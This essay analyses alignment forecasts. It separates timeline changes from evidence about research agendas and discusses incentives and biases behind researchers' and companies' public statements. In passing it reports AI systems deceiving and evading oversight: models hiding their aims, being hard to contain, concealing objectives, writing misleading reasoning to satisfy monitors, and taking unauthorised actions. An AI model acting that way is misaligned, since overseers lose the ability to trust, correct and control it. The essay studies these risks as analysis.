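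Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan happens. He thought people would probably solve alignment with enough time if they carried out Plan A really well, but overall he thought they would not solve these problems in time. Under current conditions, he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people.

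He gave several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A misaligned model may hide its aims until it is too late, so developers can't rely on quick feedback. They may have to stop several times and repeat training with a different design, and some safety measures inherently take time. He doubted that human researchers could finish even in a decade, but he thought a vast number of trustworthy AI researchers, working at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years.

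An invented example shows how much the overall risk depends on politics. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% under Plan A and 60% otherwise, a 10% chance of Plan A gives an overall risk of 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 60%, or 55.5%. Raising that chance to 50% lowers the overall risk to 37.5%.

A deal that starts and then collapses could leave the world worse off than no deal, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a renewed race would go faster. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and 100 times as much might make it ten times as fast. His group proposes that each side be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal began.

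By that 3 August interview, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A. He was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking that governments be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly supported it. The petition could make a slowdown more likely, but it was not new evidence about whether researchers would solve alignment with the extra time.

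## Telling evidence about an agenda from a change in timelines

A researcher who lowers her success estimate may have found her work harder than she thought, or she may only expect dangerous AI sooner than before. Disappointing results give funders a reason to back a different agenda, while a shorter timeline gives them a reason to favour faster work on every agenda or to try to slow AI down. A single published estimate rarely shows which change has happened, but simple arithmetic can help.

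### A race between two dates

To estimate the chance that an agenda succeeds in time, a forecaster can take each year in which dangerous AI might arrive, multiply the chance of arrival in that year by the chance that the research is finished by then, and add up the results:

P(success in time) = Σ P(arrival in year *t*) × P(finished by year *t*)

In this invented example, there are only three possible years:

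| Year *t* | Chance of arrival in year *t* | Chance research is finished by year *t* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 2032 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | | 33% |

Suppose the forecaster comes to expect AI sooner and changes the arrival chances to 60%, 30% and 10%. Her total falls to 21%. If her experiments disappoint her instead, she might keep the arrival chances the same and cut the research chances to 5%, 20% and 45%, which gives 23%. Somebody who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart, but somebody who sees the separate chances can, because a new timeline changes the arrival chances and evidence about the agenda changes the research chances.

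### The model with constant rates

In the simplest version of the model, the research finishes at a constant yearly rate *h* and dangerous AI arrives at a constant yearly rate *a*. A rate of 0.08 means a chance of roughly 8% each year and a median wait of a little under nine years. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A constant rate of 0.08 fits the last two figures fairly well but gives a lower chance of arrival by 2027 than he does.

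The race ends when either event happens. The chance that the research comes first is *h*/(*h* + *a*), so the odds of success are *h*/*a*.

| Case | *h* | *a* | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 50% |
| Shorter timeline | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Slower research | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 17% |

When the timeline and the research rate both change, the chance of success falls by 33 percentage points. How much of that fall is due to the timeline depends on which one the forecaster changes first. The timeline accounts for 21 points if she changes it first, but only 17 if she changes the research rate first.

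Using odds avoids this problem, because the shorter timeline multiplies the odds by 0.4 and the slower research multiplies them by 0.5, regardless of which change is applied first. A forecaster could therefore explain a revision by reporting one factor for each cause.

### Why estimates can fall without bad news

Suppose a researcher gives her agenda a 50% chance of success within ten years, and the deadline is fixed. If the chance of succeeding in each year, given no success so far, is constant, her estimate should be 29% after five years without success and 13% after eight. It falls because she has less time left, not because the research has gone worse than she expected.

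This predictable slide doesn't mean her first estimate was biased. At the start, she had a 29% chance of finishing in the first five years, which would raise her estimate to 100%, and a 71% chance of not finishing, which would lower it to 29%. The weighted average of those two outcomes is about 50%, her starting estimate. A calibrated forecaster's expected revision is always zero, even when a small fall is much more likely than a large rise. Outsiders mostly see the falls, because researchers who have solved a problem stop publishing odds of solving it.

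The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the same rule to argue that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If a 10% estimate had a 60% chance of rising to 20%, the average future estimate would be at least 12%, so the forecaster should already say at least 12%. Christiano, who gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance, should therefore think it at most 50% likely that he will ever say 20%.

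Carlsmith also argues that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth. Somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried over time, so steadily growing worry is a warning sign. An agenda that succeeds just before its deadline is an exception, because the evidence would move the researcher away from the truth for nine years, lowering her estimate to 7% before it jumped to 100%. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* similarly objects to the advice that people whose beliefs keep shifting in one direction should move at once to where the trend is heading.

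How much a year without success should lower an agenda's estimated chance of success depends on why the research takes time. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) point out in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that in some searches the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed even as the total chance of success falls. Suppose a team has ten candidate methods. Each has an 8% chance of being the only one that works, and there is a 20% chance that none works. After five methods fail, the total chance of success has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that the next method works has risen from 8% to 13%.

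If a team doubts that its problem is solvable at all, a lack of success is evidence about the agenda as well as a loss of time. Suppose the team starts out thinking that the agenda is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a 50% chance of success in any five-year period. After five years of failure, the probability that it is hopeless rises from 50% to 67%, and the chance of success in the next five years falls from 25% to 17%.

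An estimate falls like this only if the deadline is fixed. In the model with constant rates for both research and AI, a year in which neither event happens leaves the odds at *h*/*a*, because dangerous AI has not arrived either.

### Minimum research times and help from AI

Some research can't finish quickly, however well it goes. Suppose an agenda needs at least five years and then succeeds at a rate of 0.08 per year. If *a* is also 0.08, there is a 67% chance that dangerous AI does not arrive in those five years, and the overall chance of success is half of that, or 34%. If *a* rises to 0.20, the chance of success drops to 11%. The shorter timeline now multiplies the odds of success by about 0.23 instead of 0.4, so shorter timelines reduce the odds most for agendas with a long minimum time. The factors for research and timelines also depend slightly on the order in which the changes are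 applied, so using odds separates the two causes only approximately.

Help from AI, however, can make dangerous AI arrive much sooner without changing the odds of success. If AI triples the speed of both alignment research and the research that makes AI more capable, *h* and *a* both triple and the odds stay the same. If *h* only doubles while *a* triples, the odds fall by a third.

Ryan Greenblatt's revision in spring 2026 shows how the same evidence can affect both rates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Part of his evidence was two large software projects on which AI seemed to have done 3 to 12 months of useful work with little help. He had also used AI to complete parts of safety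 projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He expected that AI would soon often be able to automate many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research.

Greenblatt therefore had reasons to raise both *a* and *h*. He found that AI made poor choices when a task required judgment, and that its judgment was improving more slowly than its general ability to carry out long tasks. If alignment research depends more on judgment than capabilities research does, *a* will rise faster than *h*.

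Alexander's account of the race depends less on how much time is left. He asks whether an AI able to solve alignment will come before one that people could no longer stop if it wanted to eliminate them. On this account, a shorter timeline does no harm if faster progress brings both forward without changing their order. He still thinks time matters somewhat. He estimates that the chance of disaster would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. Time presumably explains only part of that difference, because the teams also differ in quality and computing power.

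### Wentworth's and MIRI's reasons

John Wentworth's 2024 update gives enough detail to separate evidence about his agenda from a change in his timelines. He had lost hope for a shared paradigm, which lowers the chance of finishing the agenda by any given date. His timelines had also become more sharply split between AI arriving early and arriving late.

Either losing hope in the field or expecting AI sooner could have taken Wentworth's estimate below 50%. Suppose he had started with a 20% chance that AI would arrive early and an 80% chance that it would arrive late. If he gave a good outcome a 10% chance in the early case and 65% in the late case, his total would be 54%. Losing hope in the field might cut the 65% to 45%, which would lower the total to 38%. If only his timelines changed, and early arrival became 35% likely, the total would be 46%. These numbers are invented, so they can't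 be used to tell which cause was larger, but Wentworth gave lost hope as his reason. His revision is therefore mainly agenda-specific evidence, although it concerns other researchers' work as well as his own.

MIRI's reasons are harder to separate. In its January 2024 update, MIRI wrote that its hope in anyone finding technical solutions "in time" had declined, which could reflect slow research, early AI, or both. But it said it was pessimistic primarily because people's technical understanding fell far short of what they would probably need. It also had short timelines before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that the new models only somewhat lowered an already low estimate.

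MIRI's policy proposals call for governments to give researchers more time, so MIRI must think that the research is more likely to be finished if more years are available. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people should first become more intelligent, a later arrival date for AI helps mainly by leaving time for that, and a few extra years of ordinary research would add little to the chance of finishing.

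### An estimate of how much work is left

In the March 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment*, Roger Dearnaley guesses that alignment is 10–20% done, and he estimates the time available separately. He reckons that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would make the total work done about 2.5 times as large in five years and alignment 25–50% done. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would be about four times as large by then, and alignment would be 40–80% done.

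Dearnaley assumes people have perhaps 5 to 20 years. He wants the work finished in about five, to be safe, and concludes that the field is not on track. He says readers can substitute their own numbers. If only two years remained, for example, growth of 20% a year would leave alignment 14–29% done.

Dearnaley's conclusion depends heavily on the five-year target. If the field kept growing 20% a year, it would finish in roughly 9 to 13 years. If dangerous AI were equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now, the field would have about a 50–75% chance of finishing first. Dearnaley would probably find that too optimistic, because he expects the last part of the work to take a disproportionate share of the effort. His 20% figure also leaves out much of the detailed checking that he hopes AI can help with. One reader of *How hard a problem is alignment* agreed with most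 of its arguments but noted that the error bars were very wide.

Dearnaley also says his estimate of the chance of disaster was once at least twice as high. He says news about alignment lowered it, partly because language models lacked some problems he had expected in other kinds of AI. Changes in his timelines sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

He knows that the direction of future revisions should be unpredictable, so he asks what his long run of good news means. It might be chance, or his earlier estimates might have been too pessimistic. It might also involve no mistake, because somebody who fears a disastrous discovery every year should become a little more hopeful each year it doesn't happen, just as a researcher waiting for a breakthrough becomes a little less hopeful each year without one.

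### The timeline swings of 2025 and 2026

If timelines drove success estimates, the estimates should have risen during 2025 and fallen in 2026. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that new models that reason before answering convinced many people in early 2025 that AGI was close. Later that year, by its account, it became clear that training on mathematics and coding had not made the models much better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and companies did not have enough chips to keep increasing that time at the same pace. Forecasters on the website Metaculus changed their date for AGI to more than two years later.

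In February 2026, 80,000 Hours added a note that timelines were "suddenly very short again". Anthropic and OpenAI had released much better coding models, and many more people had begun to find AI agents useful. The organization warned that the mood had probably changed more than the technology.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts then moved in the same direction. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. They cited faster progress on long coding tasks and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

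The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's model had given an effect that large by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

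| Period | Change in timelines | Statements about success or risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Metaculus date for AGI moves from July 2031 to November 2033 | Hubinger lowers one of three risk figures; Wentworth gives no new odds |
| January–April 2026 | Median date for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid 2030 (Lifland) | Leike is more optimistic than ever; Dalrymple cuts his extinction estimate from 40–50% to 5–8% |
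| August 2026 | AI Futures Project's dates move slightly earlier | Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover by 2040 at 35–40% |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues write that companies "are not on track to align" one, but give no odds |

The success estimates did not follow the swings in timelines. In early 2026, Leike and Dalrymple became more hopeful just as many forecasters were shortening their timelines. Hubinger, Leike and Dalrymple all drew encouragement from how models behaved, not from how much time was left. Claude Opus 4.5 contributed to both the shorter timelines and the greater hope, because it exceeded Greenblatt's expectations of AI's abilities and helped reassure Leike about alignment.

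Leike's optimism was partly about whether alignment can be solved at all, which depends less on timelines. Transformer quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

The swing in 2025 was also too small to have much effect. The Metaculus date moved back by 28 months, but a year passed meanwhile, so the time remaining grew only from 6.5 years to about 7.8. In the model with constant rates and *h* at 0.08, this raises the chance of success from 43% to 47%. Someone who describes their outlook in words, or rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, might not change their statement at all.

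Shortening timelines by the same number of years matters much more to someone who already expects AI very soon. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, which was 2.4 years away. If his median is now about a year away, and that date is the deadline, the chance of success in the model falls from 22% to 10%. A forecaster with these timelines who gave the same odds of success in August and November would need to have seen good news about alignment in between.

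Greenblatt's August figure doesn't show whether shorter timelines made him more pessimistic, because his earlier figures for different levels of effort were estimates of different things. Some small changes may also not mean anything. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster corrected their account of their timelines after looking at the numbers more closely, and said their views were not very stable.

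### A better question for forecasters

Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts, because a warning can lead people to prevent the predicted disaster. It suggests conditional forecasts might also explain some of the wide disagreement about AI risk. For a research agenda, the most useful condition is the year dangerous AI arrives.

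Somebody could ask a researcher in 2027, and again in 2029, "If AI that would be dangerous without your agenda arrives at the start of 2032, how likely is it that you will have reached your goal by then?" The two should agree on what counts as the goal. Asking about 2030 and 2040 as well would let readers combine the answers with their own timelines. The researcher should also state how much help from AI she assumes. AI that arrives in 2030 will probably resemble today's models, while AI that arrives in 2040 may be of a different kind, and her agenda may suit one better than the other.

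Even with the year fixed, her answer should fall as time runs out. If she says 40% at the start of 2027, has not finished by the start of 2029, and thinks unfinished research has the same chance of finishing each year, she should then say about 26%. Regardless of any change in her timelines, an answer of 35% would mean the research had gone better than she expected, and 15% would mean it had gone worse.

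## Incentives and biases behind public statements

Even when a question about her agenda is carefully worded, a researcher may prefer one answer because she needs to keep her staff or please a donor. She may also make honest errors that always lean the same way.

An incentive to make a claim can make the claim very weak evidence, though it does not show that the claim is false. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of saying its alignment work is going well if that is true, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the work was going well should raise that estimate to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, after hearing the claim. Now suppose the company has a 30% chance of admitting to serious trouble if the trouble is real, and a 5% chance if it isn't. That admission should raise a listener's estimate that the trouble is real from 50% to about 86%.

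### What companies gain from confidence

A company can recruit more easily if it sounds able to solve alignment. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". They believe no rival would act as responsibly. That belief gives people a reason to join only if they think Anthropic has some chance of making superintelligence safe.

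Expressing confidence in alignment also helps a company sell its models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves frequent releases. A company that said it could not align its next model would struggle to justify releasing it. Anthropic expects the market to reward trustworthy systems, but it also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

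Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably dangerous. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. That may be true, but both companies also have a financial reason to want it to be true as they prepare to sell shares.

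Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, seems to contradict this account of its incentives. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also said that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

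These admissions go against the company's interests less than they seem to. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors. A company that leaves one out may face lawsuits later. Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. A warning that AI "could" pose existential risks gives no probability, so somebody who put the risk at 0.1% and somebody who put it at 30% could both sign it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

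Incentives can bias public statements even when the people making them are sincere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the OpenAI staff he met were earnest about the mission, though he acknowledged that he had mostly met people who cared about safety. He still thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that a sincere team may not be enough, since OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the team was vague and other people decided how many chips it got.

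### Nonprofits and individual researchers

A nonprofit has to persuade donors instead of customers. Some donors may give more to a group that sounds alarmed and others to one that sounds hopeful, so the direction of any bias depends on who the group's donors are. MIRI's turn to policy in 2024, for example, could have put off some donors and attracted others. There is little evidence that donors' wishes have changed anyone's published odds. Christiano's 10% chance for ARC's most ambitious goals would do little to attract donors on its own, although he published it alongside an argument that the work was an exceptional opportunity.

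Individuals may have money at stake too. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI shares he could not yet sell were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues don't dwell on theirs. A financial stake can influence people who never think about it, but some evidence suggests that it does not determine what they believe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so they should be the least concerned if shares determined opinions.

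Concerns about morale and standing also affect public estimates. Yudkowsky felt that admitting ignorance had lowered his status among AI researchers, and many readers later objected to the defeatism of his "Death with Dignity" post. Researchers who see such reactions learn that stating very low estimates draws disapproval, and some may keep theirs private.

### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge their own projects when they have no financial incentive to do so. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979, and Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

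In the first study, researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis and asked each for a best estimate of when they would finish, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average predicted time | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
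| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer. More than half of the students missed even their own worst-case estimate.

In the third study, students thought aloud while they made predictions. They mostly described how they would do the work, and only 7% of their remarks concerned past projects. When asked about a time they had finished late, they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that occasion, which gave them no reason to expect the next project to run late.

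The fourth study tested a remedy on 123 students who had a computer exercise to complete within one or two weeks. Students who received no special instructions predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group recalled past assignments, which barely helped. A third group did the same, but also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those without instructions. Individual predictions were no more accurate, but they were now as likely to be too long as too short.

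*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists evidence for it in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. Alignment researchers have little reason to think they are exempt. Wentworth's core theory, for instance, has taken longer than he privately planned. However, one late project could be bad luck, and his published odds were more cautious than his private schedule.

The experiments are a limited guide to research. The students knew their tasks could be done, whereas nobody knows whether some alignment problems have a solution. The planning fallacy is about when people finish, so it gives more reason to distrust a deadline like OpenAI's than an estimate with no time limit. The experiments also give little reason to set ambitious targets. Students with a one-week deadline finished in about half the time of those with two weeks, but the exercise took only an hour, so the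 deadline changed when they started, not how fast they could work.

Two other findings are reasons not to simply discount every hopeful researcher's estimate. Students who predicted they would take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77, so biased estimates can still be useful for comparing projects. In the fifth study, people who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated the time, and a critic of somebody else's agenda may make the same mistake.

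### The optimizer's curse

A funder can end up with an inflated estimate even if every adviser is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, because they are likely to have overestimated its value.

Suppose ten research agendas each have a true 10% chance of success. A funder's estimate of each is right on average but has a random error, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the highest of the ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

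10% + 1.54 × 5% ≈ 18%

Suppose a funder estimates the chance of success for ten agendas, each with a true chance of 10%, and backs the one with the highest estimate, 18%. If the estimates are independent and equally likely to fall above or below 10%, the chance that all ten are 10% or lower is 1 in 1,024, so the highest is almost certain to be too high. As she learns more over the next few years, her estimate drifts from 18% towards 10%. Outsiders may conclude that the research went badly or that somebody oversold it, even though neither happened.

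A researcher makes the same kind of choice when she joins the agenda she finds most promising, and a whole field can too. The curse may help explain why DeepMind's team came to think the field had overinvested in sparse autoencoders, but fashion or bad luck could also be part of the reason.

The expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to one set of results. If one agenda had a true 30% chance of success and the other nine had 10%, it would nearly always have the highest estimate, and that estimate would be about right on average. The curse is worst when the options are about equally good, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

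Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The forecaster first estimates how much the true chances of success differ among agendas of this kind. If they vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors in her estimates are equally large, she should move every estimate halfway back to 10%, so 18% becomes 14%. If she believes the true chances hardly differ, she should move her estimates nearly all the way to 10%. The correction would also remove the predictable disappointment, as calibration requires. Choosing the average is the hard part in practice, because no alignment agenda has yet reached its final goal and nobody knows the usual success rate.

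The same arithmetic can inflate estimates of danger. If ten equally well-informed people estimate the probability of a catastrophe and a journalist quotes the highest figure, that figure will usually be too high.

### Who stays and who leaves

Researchers choose which agendas to work on, so those working on an agenda are not a random sample of the people who have examined it. Suppose ten researchers work on an agenda. Five give it a 30% chance of success and five give it 10%, for an average of 20%. If four of the less optimistic researchers leave, the average among those who remain rises to about 27%, although nobody has changed their mind.

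David Matolcsi explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* how he became sceptical of the research he had worked on at ARC for a little over a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimates in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left within several months. According to Fortune (2024), many of OpenAI's new hires had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had more often come from AI research or safety.

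Selection can also make safety researchers too pessimistic. If people leave the field because they think present methods will be enough, as Garriga-Alonso did, those who remain will overstate how dangerous AI is, even as they overstate how much their own agendas would help.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to the odds of success, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and took his plan with him. Some worried people stay. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still leading alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

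### Terms that kept leavers quiet

Former employees could correct for this selection if they were free to explain why they left. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to agree never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret (summarised in IT Brew, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, risked losing shares they had already earned.

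Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Gizmodo then reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to documents leaked to Vox. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that OpenAI released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its exit paperwork.

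A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, so outsiders cannot assume that someone who left quietly before that date was content. It is hard to say how many people the terms silenced. Leike criticised OpenAI publicly within days of resigning. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $2 million in shares at risk, according to TIME.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies publicly called for a "right to warn" about dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he had made only one specific complaint, about a Microsoft product test, and that Microsoft denied it. The group had written in its letter that confidentiality agreements barred employees from saying more. Outsiders could not tell whether the employees had little to report or were not free to report what they knew.

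By April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees had criticised the company in a court filing. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, attacked Altman's integrity in a declaration. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, so he no longer had an employee's incentive to protect OpenAI, but he did have an incentive to criticise a competitor.

### What employees told Axios in November 2026

Reporters can sometimes reach people who will speak only anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy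 the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company denies that employees have these doubts.

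Much of what the sources described was already public. Anthropic had told investors that its models were getting harder to monitor, and Pachocki had called for companies to slow down. In September, Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Other public statements sound calmer. In August, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The risk report also mentioned a "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. The two accounts may be compatible, since they are three months apart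 and Mills's sources could have meant different models.

Anonymous sources have little reputation to gain and could lose their jobs, which makes their worry more believable. But worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The concern extends well beyond two dozen people, since more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Neither the letter nor the Axios report gives odds, and both are about the present pace and present models. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release this year could still expect alignment research to succeed eventually.

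### What makes a statement more credible

Pessimists have incentives too. Someone who predicts disaster may gain an audience, donations or influence over policy, and someone who resigned in protest has a reason to keep believing the resignation was justified. A company can advertise the power of its products by warning about them, and its warnings may encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Readers can find a motive for almost any estimate, so it is more useful to look at what the speaker risked and how others could check the claim.

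| Feature | Example | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A cost to the speaker | Kokotajlo risked about $2 million to stay free to criticise OpenAI | Shows that he was sincere, not that he was right |
| A stated failure condition | Christiano thinks that if ARC's current bet is wrong, it may find out within 6 to 12 months | ARC will largely judge this itself |
| A bet | A researcher who gives a milestone a 10% chance stakes $10 to win $90 | The milestone may matter little to the final goal |
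| Agreement from people without a stake | An outside expert's praise for logical induction persuaded Open Philanthropy to take MIRI's work more seriously | Outsiders may not have time to understand the work |

A sacrifice has to be real and lasting to make a company's public statements more credible. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, and so lost time in a race. But Nolan reports that by 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

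Bets require both sides to agree on a date and on what would count as success, which most success estimates leave out. They work badly for catastrophe, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. To get around this, the optimist can pay at the start and the pessimist can repay a larger sum if the world is still there on the agreed date. But that kind of bet tests a forecast of doom, whereas a bet about an agenda needs a milestone that researchers can check well before dangerous AI arrives.

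Few experts have no stake in the answer. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but these respondents also have careers in AI. Often the best substitute for a disinterested expert is one who hoped for the opposite result, because their conclusion is hard to attribute to wishful thinking. The researchers who compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes are an example.
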